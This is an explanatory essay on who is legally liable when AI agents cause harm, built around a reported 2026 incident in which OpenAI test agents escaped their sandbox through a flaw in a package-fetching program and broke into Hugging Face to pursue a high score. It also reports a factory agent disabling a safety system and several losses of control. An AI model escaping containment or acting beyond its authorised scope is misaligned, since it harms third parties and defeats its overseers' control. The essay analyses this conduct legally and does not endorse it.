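*Incapacitation*, or making someone unable to offend again, is easier to achieve with an AI agent than with a person. The operator can take away the agent's passwords or shut it down as soon as it looks dangerous. This doesn't require a conviction, just as an Indian official doesn't need one to remove a dangerous tiger. The main difficulty is that developers publish some models for anyone to download, and shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others.

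Retraining can *reform* a model in the sense that it behaves better afterwards. A prison course offers people skills or reasons to change, which they can reject, while retraining directly changes the numbers that produce the model's behaviour. Developers can also rerun the original situation to check the result, though the model may still behave badly in other situations.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing future robots that could revise their own beliefs, desires and values and learn from experience. Such a robot might learn from punishment much as a person does. But there would be little reason to punish it if an engineer could correct it directly. Stuart and Kneer warn that robots that learn from people's blame may come to prefer riskier actions if people blame them less when the robots do more harm.

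*Public condemnation* is probably the strongest reason to punish a machine, because it can benefit victims even if the machine understands nothing. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that people harmed by a robot may need revenge on it for psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch accept that a conviction could reassure victims that their rights matter. But they say that punishing AI to satisfy a demand for revenge would be like giving in to a mob, and they worry that a conviction would suggest that the machine is a responsible actor like a human. Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots, thinks that cruelty to robots could encourage bad behaviour towards others.

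It is also unclear whether victims would be satisfied. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call for more research on this and warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the legal response to harm by AI falls short of what the public expects. Punishing companies has left people dissatisfied before. Danaher notes that fining the banks after the 2008 financial crisis did not satisfy the many people who wanted individual bankers to be punished.

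### The retribution gap

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Later that year, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. The vans had not killed her, and damaging them punished nobody who had. Danaher had predicted two years earlier that machines would leave people with this kind of frustrated desire. He called the problem the *retribution gap*, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

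1. When someone or something causes serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment.
2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more of this harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the humans who made or ran them.
4. In many cases, neither the robots nor those humans will deserve it.
5. People will then want retribution, and there will be nobody fit to receive it.

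To support the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off. Other research found that people tend to match a punishment to how blameworthy the offender is, even when they say they care more about deterrence.

The fourth step depends partly on doubts about whether robots have the mental states that blame requires. As for the humans, a robot that learns may behave in ways that its makers did not intend and had no reason to expect. A large team may have built it, so even if several people made small mistakes, perhaps none of them deserves a punishment that matches the harm.

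Danaher distinguishes the problem of finding someone to blame from the problem of compensation. An insurance fund or a strict liability rule can provide compensation to an injured person when nobody is at fault, but the public still has no guilty person to blame.

One reply is that people will blame the robot. In the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and perhaps angry victims could get the same relief. Danaher doubts that this would work for machines that look nothing like people, such as military drones. Blaming robots could also be dangerous, because a company might avoid blame by designing a robot that attracts it.

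Thomas Hellström suggests treating the companies that release robots like military commanders, who can be responsible for what their troops do. Senior managers would know in advance that they were responsible for what their robots did, which would make it fairer to punish them and give them a reason to be careful. Danaher thinks this might close the gap, but warns that the rule could conflict with people's sense of who deserves punishment, since a manager who had taken every reasonable precaution might not seem to deserve prison.

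Someone who believes in desert could also deny that the gap matters, because if nobody deserves punishment for a harm, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this, but he fears that people determined to punish someone will find a scapegoat. That risk arises only if people act on their desire to punish, and *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether the desire gives them any reason to. It offers a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a moral intuition by explaining where it comes from. If the argument works, the wish to punish someone for Herzberg's death is not evidence that anyone deserved punishment.

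People may also deserve more blame than the fourth step implies. OpenAI's poor precautions helped make the attack on Hugging Face possible, so there may well be people to blame. But their fault was carelessness, and punishing them for that may not satisfy someone who wants to see a deliberate break-in punished.

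## Who is at fault when no human intended what the machine did?

The retribution gap concerns people's wish to punish someone. An older and broader worry is that no human is at fault for some of the harm machines do. Philosophers call this the *responsibility gap*. If this gap exists, people harmed by AI agents may have nobody to sue under laws that require fault, and prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

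### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article about machines that learn. When a crane drops its load, the operator may have misused it or the manufacturer may have built it badly, and each can fairly answer for the part of its behaviour that they controlled. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning in use slips out of both kinds of control, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that nobody chose in detail. Reduced to its premises, the argument is short:

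1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Learning machines do some things that nobody could predict or control.
3. The machines are not responsible for those things either.
4. So nobody is.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and the commander did not choose the target. Sparrow thought blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

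The first premise is too strong. Someone who leaves a loaded pistol in a nursery cannot predict which child will pick it up or control where the child points it, but is still to blame if a child gets shot. Gervais and Nay make a similar point about criminal law, where a person who consciously takes a serious risk can be guilty without anticipating how the harm will happen. Their example is a trading system that learns on its own how to manipulate a market. Nobody planned the manipulation, but the firm's managers may have known that a system rewarded only for profit might try it.

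This reply limits the gap to harm that nobody could reasonably have expected, and even that may not be a gap. If a well-built bridge collapses in a storm worse than any on record, nobody is to blame, and people do not usually look for a culprit. But a storm has no goal, whereas a break-in that an AI agent planned seems to call for a wrongdoer, even if everyone involved was careful. The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the gap altogether in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, because he thinks that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technology.

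The gap also narrows with experience. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack. Whether there is a gap in a given case therefore depends a good deal on what the people involved knew, or should have known, at the time.

### Negligence in the break-ins

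A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would and someone is harmed as a result. Nobody has to prove what the company or its AI agent intended. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, therefore thinks that compensation claims over the attack on Hugging Face may raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal charges.

OpenAI looks vulnerable to such a claim. It set its models to exploit software flaws, switched off some of their safety filters, and relied on a test environment whose only link to the outside was a program for fetching software packages. The models found a flaw in that program and used it to get out. OpenAI could reply that the flaw was previously unknown, so ordinary care would not have revealed it. But a company testing how well its models exploit software flaws has some reason to expect them to exploit one it has missed.

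Anthropic made the more mundane mistake of failing to check that its exercises were sealed off. That may well be negligence, but it is harder to call it recklessness, because someone who believes an exercise is sealed off is not consciously taking the risk that it isn't.

A court could also combine the knowledge of different OpenAI employees, such as the team that noticed an agent online in May and the staff who disabled the safeguards. The company might then appear more aware of the danger than any one employee was. Even a plaintiff with a strong negligence claim might not recover much, because many American courts limit such claims when the loss is purely financial.

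### What US hacking law requires

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most of its offences require intention or knowledge, as the wording in VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1030* illustrates. These are the provisions closest to the break-ins:

| Provision | Conduct | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Getting information through unauthorised access | The access must be intentional |
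| (a)(4) | Using unauthorised access to further a fraud and obtain something of value | The access must be knowing, with intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | The sending must be knowing and the damage intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Causing damage through unauthorised access | The access must be intentional and the damage reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss through unauthorised access | The access must be intentional, but the damage need not be |

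The agents that attacked Hugging Face got in on purpose, and many recognised that they had no permission. They had something like the intention required for the offence of unauthorised access, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the offence. OpenAI can, but there is no sign that anyone there wanted access to Hugging Face's systems.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could use the recklessness provision, (a)(5)(B). They could argue that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk by testing such a capable model with safeguards disabled and a route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers. The damage might also be disputed, because the Act defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data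 or systems, and copying confidential files does not obviously cause that.

Courts can also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out, which is called *wilful blindness*. Gervais and Nay think that a developer that declines to test how its system behaves under stress might qualify. But an OpenAI employee who saw a warning sign and failed to understand it was not deliberately avoiding the truth. The doctrine also substitutes only for knowledge, whereas the Act requires intentional access.

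Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before they reduce safeguards, since a documented risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness. A memo that identifies the danger and explains why the precautions seemed adequate is evidence of care, but it can also help the prosecution because it proves that the company knew about the danger.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of the Act against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues think this increases the risk for companies that test AI agents. The order may make prosecutors more willing to investigate, but an executive order cannot change the elements of a crime. Its wording also better fits a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers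 than a company whose agent does so unexpectedly.

### The Morris worm

The closest American precedent is *United States v. Morris*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. In November 1988, he released it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from.

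Morris did not want the worm to disrupt anything. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and if so, it normally didn't install another. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Copies piled up and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged for them to arrive in time.

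A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. The court held instead that "intentionally", in the version of the Act then in force, applied only to the access.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. They also cite a 2021 decision about Porsche, which had allegedly damaged cars by accident through a remote software update. The judge found that the claimant had adequately alleged the intent the Act requires. Neither case involved unintended access, as OpenAI's does. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update, so only the damage was unintended. OpenAI set its agents to attack practice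 programs in a closed environment and did not intend the access either.

The reasoning in *Morris* may even help OpenAI, because the court noted that Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. The case would apply to someone who sends an AI agent into a bank's network to copy customer records, if the agent then crashes the network. That person could not escape liability by proving they never wanted the crash.

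### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law raises much the same problem. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who makes a computer do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't have to succeed, so the offence covers some failed attacks. But if OpenAI had run its tests in London, prosecutors would still have needed to find a person with that intent and knowledge.

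Section 3 could be a better fit for a person who acts through an AI agent. It applies to somebody who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether the act will impair it, and "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done. HSF Kramer doubts that it covers a person who did not know that the agent would act against an outside computer, because the recklessness concerns the harm that a deliberate act might do. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm through hacking.

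### Innocent agents

Hallevy's first model, in which a person uses an AI system to commit a crime, extends an existing rule about people who commit crimes through someone or something else. A woman who sends a five-year-old into a shop to take a watch is as guilty of the theft as if she had taken it herself. The child is an *innocent agent*, someone who carries out the act but lacks the understanding or mental state to be guilty. A thief who trains a dog to snatch handbags is guilty for a similar reason, although a lawyer might call the dog an instrument. The rule also covers a poisoner who hands a deadly syringe to an unsuspecting nurse.

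An AI agent fills the same role if someone tells it to break into a hospital's records and it works out how. Gervais and Nay accept this reasoning for less capable systems used as tools. It is not clear why greater capability should matter when the user wanted exactly what the system did.

The doctrine does not make the user guilty when the user had no such aim, because it transfers only the act, not the state of mind. If the woman sends the child only to buy milk, and the child steals a watch on the way out, she is not a thief. If she knew that the child often stole, she may have been careless or even reckless, but neither is enough for theft.

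OpenAI is more like someone who sends a child to buy milk than someone who sends a child to steal, although this child had been told to practise stealing in a locked room. The doctrine could matter more for the AI agent MJ Rathbun if its operator secretly asked for the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh.

### Who has gone to court?

There were no reports of criminal charges over the 2026 break-ins by early December. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but indicated that it would not sue. Instead, its chief executive asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI did not initially agree to either.

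In late September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in what seems to be the first suit over the incident. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST does not claim to be a victim of hacking and wants an order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. It bases its right to sue on the state's unfair competition law and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, says it spent staff time and resources responding to the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST relies on a California law against intentional unauthorised access, so it may face the same problem as a federal prosecutor.

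State governments have mostly avoided that problem. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under consumer protection law in August, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). California sued in November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which here means creating a danger to the public. Neither state would have to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

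California's case depends on what OpenAI could have expected. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), OpenAI describes the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions could be right. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open does not direct the tiger to attack anyone, but can foresee that it might.

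The state also cites at least 80 incidents, which IBTimes UK describes as cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may still matter, because each loss of control makes it harder for OpenAI to call the next one a surprise. OpenAI replied, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That could help OpenAI if it shows that the company met industry standards, but those standards could themselves be too lax.

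### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that courts should stop looking for a human intention when no human intended what the machine did. They assume that present AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so if liability required intention, a company could escape it by giving a person's job to a machine. Their guiding principle is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

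They propose two legal strategies. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, whatever happens inside it. The second is to replace requirements of purpose, knowledge or recklessness with an *objective standard*, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does from a financial adviser who must put clients first, the AI system's operator would have to meet that higher standard.

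In either case, humans and companies are responsible. They could be liable for what an AI agent does on their behalf, for designing, training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when a reasonable person would know it might cause harm.

Ayres and Balkin's clearest example is defamation. Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a politician. American law protects a journalist who makes a false statement about a public figure unless the journalist knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. They think a chatbot has no such state of mind, so they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the system, filtering its output and warning users. The company that built the underlying model, the one that adapted it and the one that offered it to the public would each have duties suited to its role. A user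 who published the list could also be liable, because a reasonable user knows that chatbots make things up.

The politician would then have an easier claim against the chatbot's maker than against a newspaper that printed the same falsehood. Ayres and Balkin defend this difference. They argue that the law is lenient with journalists because people who fear being sued for an honest mistake may stay silent, and society loses what they would have said. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. But its makers would have to pay the damages, so they might block the chatbot from discussing politicians' crimes at all, including real ones.

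The proposed presumption of intent also goes further than the rule Ayres and Balkin cite to support it, the "substantial certainty" test from Brian Dailey's case. A result can be foreseeable but far from certain. The British Parliament ended a similar practice in murder trials in 1967.

Objective standards make the most sense where the remedy is compensation. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law among the areas that depend on intention, but their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are about civil claims. If a court applied their second strategy to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a badly supervised test could become a federal crime.

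### Intent for particular purposes

Gervais and Nay would keep the idea of intent and use it selectively. For them, a court should ask whether there is a good reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the rule at issue, and if so, which human or company should answer for it. They propose five factors:

- *Autonomy and initiative*: whether the system starts actions and chooses its own means, and how far it goes beyond its instructions.
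- *Goal persistence*: whether it adapts to obstacles and keeps working towards the same objective.
- *Inducement of reliance*: whether its design leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- *Opacity*: whether even its designers are unable to explain or reconstruct what it did.
- *Deployment context*: whether it operates in a high-risk area such as healthcare or finance, or deals with children or other vulnerable people.

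The answer could differ between areas of law. A court might treat a chatbot's behaviour as intentional in a bereaved family's lawsuit against its maker, but not in a criminal prosecution. Responsibility would then depend on what each party controlled. Developers choose the training and objectives, deployers choose the setting and safeguards, other firms build the system into their work, and users decide how much to rely on it. Gervais and Nay want to prevent any of them from using the machine's autonomy as an excuse.

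In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would ask whether the people who released the system consciously took an unjustifiable risk, rather than attribute a guilty mind to the system itself. They suggest that legislators could create offences for dangerously deploying poorly controlled AI, even when no harm results. Such a law would avoid the main obstacle in the hacking statutes, because the crime would be the deployment itself. They warn that a broad version could discourage useful innovation, and they would use criminal law only as a last resort.

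Only the first two factors are much help in judging whether a system was pursuing a goal, and neither shows that the *harm* was part of that goal. The factory agent that disabled a safety system would score highly on both, although the worker's death was a side effect. The other three are better reasons for demanding care than for finding intent. Opacity is the strangest, because being unable to explain an act is hardly evidence that it was deliberate. Gervais and Nay include it partly to stop companies from benefiting when they cannot explain their own systems, but a court could do that by making the company prove that it took care. The list also has no weights or thresholds, so two judges could apply it and disagree.

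### A careful company

Both proposals would probably make OpenAI liable for the attack on Hugging Face, though on different evidence. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would look mainly at OpenAI's precautions and what it could have foreseen. A court following Gervais and Nay would also give weight to the agents' reasoning, since it records how they chose their target and kept going.

The proposals give different answers if OpenAI had been careful. Suppose it had kept all its monitoring on, paid outside experts to attack the test environment and fixed every weakness they found. Suppose the agents had still escaped, by a method no expert had thought possible, and spent two days getting into Hugging Face.

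OpenAI would not be at fault under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. Their presumption of intent would not help Hugging Face either, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen the break-in. Hugging Face would bear its own loss unless some rule of liability without fault applied.

Under Gervais and Nay's factors, by contrast, the agents' ingenuity strengthens the case for treating the break-in as intentional, because it took their actions further from what people had told them to do. A court could then attribute an intentional intrusion to a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. Gervais and Nay defend this by comparing AI agents with human agents, whose employers generally bear the risk of how they use their discretion. OpenAI could answer that it gave the agents discretion only inside the exercise.

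This result would also be difficult to confine to civil cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over the same violations that prosecutors can charge, and courts generally give such a law one meaning in both settings, as a federal appeals court did with the Act in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). If an agent's intention were enough to make OpenAI liable to Hugging Face, a judge would need a good reason to say that it was not enough for a conviction. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems fairer to the careful company, but it leaves the loss with a victim who was no more at fault.

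### California's AB 316

When LASST announced its suit, it said that AI developers should not escape the consequences of unsafe decisions by claiming that "an AI did it", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. California had already limited that defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

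Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still offer other evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued for negligence in California, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by pointing out that the agents chose their own target, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to. The two arguments can be hard to separate, because a system's autonomy is often the reason nobody predicted what it did.

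AB 316 also does not remove the need to prove intention when a claim requires it. If LASST has to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI can reply that it never meant to access them. That reply disputes something LASST has to prove, rather than using the agents' autonomy as an excuse.

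## Should the law treat an AI system like an animal, an employee or a product?

If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, a law based on fault would have left Hugging Face to pay for its own clean-up. But the law already makes some people pay for harm that they neither intended nor carelessly allowed. Legal scholars have proposed extending several of these rules to AI systems. The choice between them affects who pays and what the victim has to prove:

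| Model | Who pays | What the victim has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animal | The keeper | The animal did the harm, through a danger typical of such animals |
| Dog | The keeper | The dog did the harm and, in many places, the keeper knew it was dangerous |
| Employee | The employer | The employee committed a wrong in the course of the job |
| Product | The manufacturer, and sometimes the seller | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
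| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries it on | The activity caused the harm, through the risk that makes it so dangerous |

### Animals and their keepers

In 2009, Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed treating robots as animals when deciding who is liable for the harm they do. In a later paper, they and a colleague divided robots into dangerous and safe, and suggested that dangerous robots might need bans or restrictions like those on dangerous dogs. Kate Darling made a broader case for the comparison in her 2021 book *The New Breed*. She told WIRED that people compare robots with humans too readily, and that animals are a better guide because they also sense, decide and learn. Proposals to hold a robot itself accountable reminded her of medieval trials of animals. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022) points out that the comparison also avoids arguments about how autonomous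 a robot is.

Supporters of applying dog law to AI add that businesses could predict their liability and courts could draw on a large body of precedent. But where a dog's keeper is liable only if he knew it was dangerous, the rule is hard to transfer to software, because a break-in is evidence about every copy of a model and not just the one that did it. After July 2026, anyone running a model that had attacked Hugging Face arguably knew it was dangerous. The developer could reply that its next version is a different model, so the attack doesn't prove that anyone knew the new version was dangerous.

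The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. According to a summary from the University of Bergen, they accept that people can train both and become attached to both, but stress that animals suffer and robots do not. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) accepts only some of their criticisms. Suffering matters a great deal to how people should treat an animal. It has little to do with who pays when the animal bites someone, since a venomous spider's keeper would owe the victim just as much if spiders felt nothing.

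A more important difference for liability is that an AI agent, unlike a tiger, has a developer who designed and trained it as well as an operator who runs it. If only the operator counted as its keeper, a small business that rented an agent would have to pay for harm caused by tendencies it could neither detect nor change. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't raise this problem, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. An agent also follows instructions, often from people who are not its keeper. If a customer persuades a shop's agent to harass a rival, the customer wanted the harm, but the shop is the agent's keeper.

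A tiger can hurt only the people it can reach, so its keeper knows roughly who is at risk and can build a fence. An AI agent can reach computers on the other side of the world, and its operator can run a thousand copies at once. The law could still hold the operator strictly liable, but both the operator and an insurer would find it much harder to estimate the possible cost.

Florida's Burmese pythons more closely resemble an agent whose keeper has disappeared. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first ones into the Everglades, where they multiplied and ate much of the native wildlife. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare them with robots that keep operating after their owners abandon them. In both cases, a victim may find nobody to sue, or only somebody who can't pay.

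Under English animal law, the last keeper stays liable after an animal escapes, but the victim still has to find that person. As the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack without identifying the model behind it, and found out only because OpenAI came forward. Stone and Stone suggest tagging individual AI systems, which would make owners easier to trace. Tags would be less useful for an agent that never had an owner. Lopez (2026) says in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability doesn't cover such an agent either.

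### Employees and their employers

Weil points out that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired, trained and instructed the employee with care. OpenAI avoids this liability when an AI agent does the same thing, because the agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach.

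Even if legislators gave AI systems such duties, the employer would pay only for wrongs connected with the job. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door and breaks his arm, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI would be liable for the attack on Hugging Face because its agents were pursuing the goal it had set them, a high score. But a developer would probably not have to pay for harm done by an agent pursuing an unintended goal acquired in training, since that agent would be more like the bouncer who left his post. The employee model would therefore work worst when an agent had turned against its developer's purposes, which is arguably the most worrying case.

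Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, defends the employee model by calling an AI system a "judgment-proof" agent, one that cannot pay for the harm it does. The person or company that controls the system, its *principal*, should pay instead, because only the principal can respond to the threat of damages by taking more care, buying insurance or using the system less. Lior rightly argues that comparisons with animals and products have the same structure, in which a human answers for something that cannot, but which human answers may depend on the model. If a hospital relies on a diagnostic system that another company built, the hospital would probably have to pay under the employee model, and the builder under the product model.

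It can also be hard to say who the employer is. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, so it has no single principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) adds that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives and monitoring, might not work on a system that makes decisions very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret.

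Courts have already held companies liable for what their AI systems write. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A German court has since held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. Willison (2026) quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders defending the German ruling. Like Ayres and Balkin's proposal, their argument aims to stop companies from escaping liability by replacing people with machines. The Canadian tribunal didn't need to treat the chatbot as an employee, because Air Canada was responsible for the information on its own website. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers.

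The employee model also makes the machine's intention relevant again. An employer can be liable without intending anything, but only if the employee committed a wrong, and some wrongs, such as fraud and battery, require intent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks courts could apply this requirement to AI agents, because an agent that pursues means to its goals has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

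Ramakrishnan finds it much harder to say when a machine has been negligent. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made this up, a court might call it careless. If it accurately repeated a faulty database supplied by its developer, it may have been as careful as anyone could expect, in which case the developer would not be vicariously liable for the same bad advice. A court could compare the system's error rate with that of human professionals, but the comparison would become uninformative once most of them used the same system. If nearly every doctor relied on one diagnostic model, that model could hardly perform worse than the average doctor.

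### Products and their manufacturers

Product liability depends on whether a product is defective, so nobody has to decide whether an AI system behaved like a careless or dishonest person. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* reports that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software and AI as products. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely.

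Suppose a factory in Germany buys an AI agent in 2027, and the agent switches off a safety system to meet a deadline, as in the earlier example. The dead worker's family could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent not to do that. But the developer could generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The Directive might therefore fail to help victims of unforeseeable behaviour.

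Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Directive even if the attack had happened in Europe after it took effect. Only individuals can claim, and the Directive covers damage to data only if the data is not for professional use. OpenAI was also using the agents in its own tests, and one of the models was unreleased. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software if its maker supplies it outside a business.

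A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped a wider range of victims, but they would still have had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an AI agent attacks a company in Europe, the company must therefore rely mainly on national law.

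American courts often judge a product's safety by what a consumer would expect, which can leave other people unprotected. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which somebody had made a bomb out of fertiliser. The claim against the manufacturer failed because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a customer might be happy with an agent that finished its work by breaking into somebody else's computer. The European test is broader because it is based on the safety that *a person* is entitled to expect.

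Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI systems mostly resemble traditional products and tort law needs adjustment rather than a complete overhaul. Critics of existing law say AI is too unpredictable for victims to prove what caused their injuries. Herbosch replies that courts already face this problem in medical cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient.

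Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a *manufacturing defect*. Under American law, manufacturers are strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, but a *design* usually counts as defective only if a reasonable alternative was available. Herbosch's approach would therefore spare victims an expensive argument about how else the developer could have designed the system. But as Ramakrishnan notes, a manufacturing defect is generally a flaw in a particular item. Every copy of a model comes from the same training data, so bad data is more like a design flaw. Herbosch's analysis also covers only AI that performs specific tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more versatile.

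More than one company may be responsible for a defective agent. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. According to *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a developer might also be liable for failing to warn its business customers that an agent could enter other people's systems without being told to. That claim would mainly help the customer, because warning the customer does little to protect the company whose systems the agent enters.

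### Dangerous activities

Some activities are dangerous even when people do them carefully. In American law, a company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for any damage, even if it followed every safety procedure. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category as blasting and keeping wild animals. He thinks it would be hard to prove that OpenAI was negligent, since it had rules against such behaviour, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment. The evidence about its missed warnings suggests it was less careful than that. Weil's argument applies either way, because it concerns the danger that remains even when a company is careful.

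American courts consider six factors when they decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- how likely it is to cause harm
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

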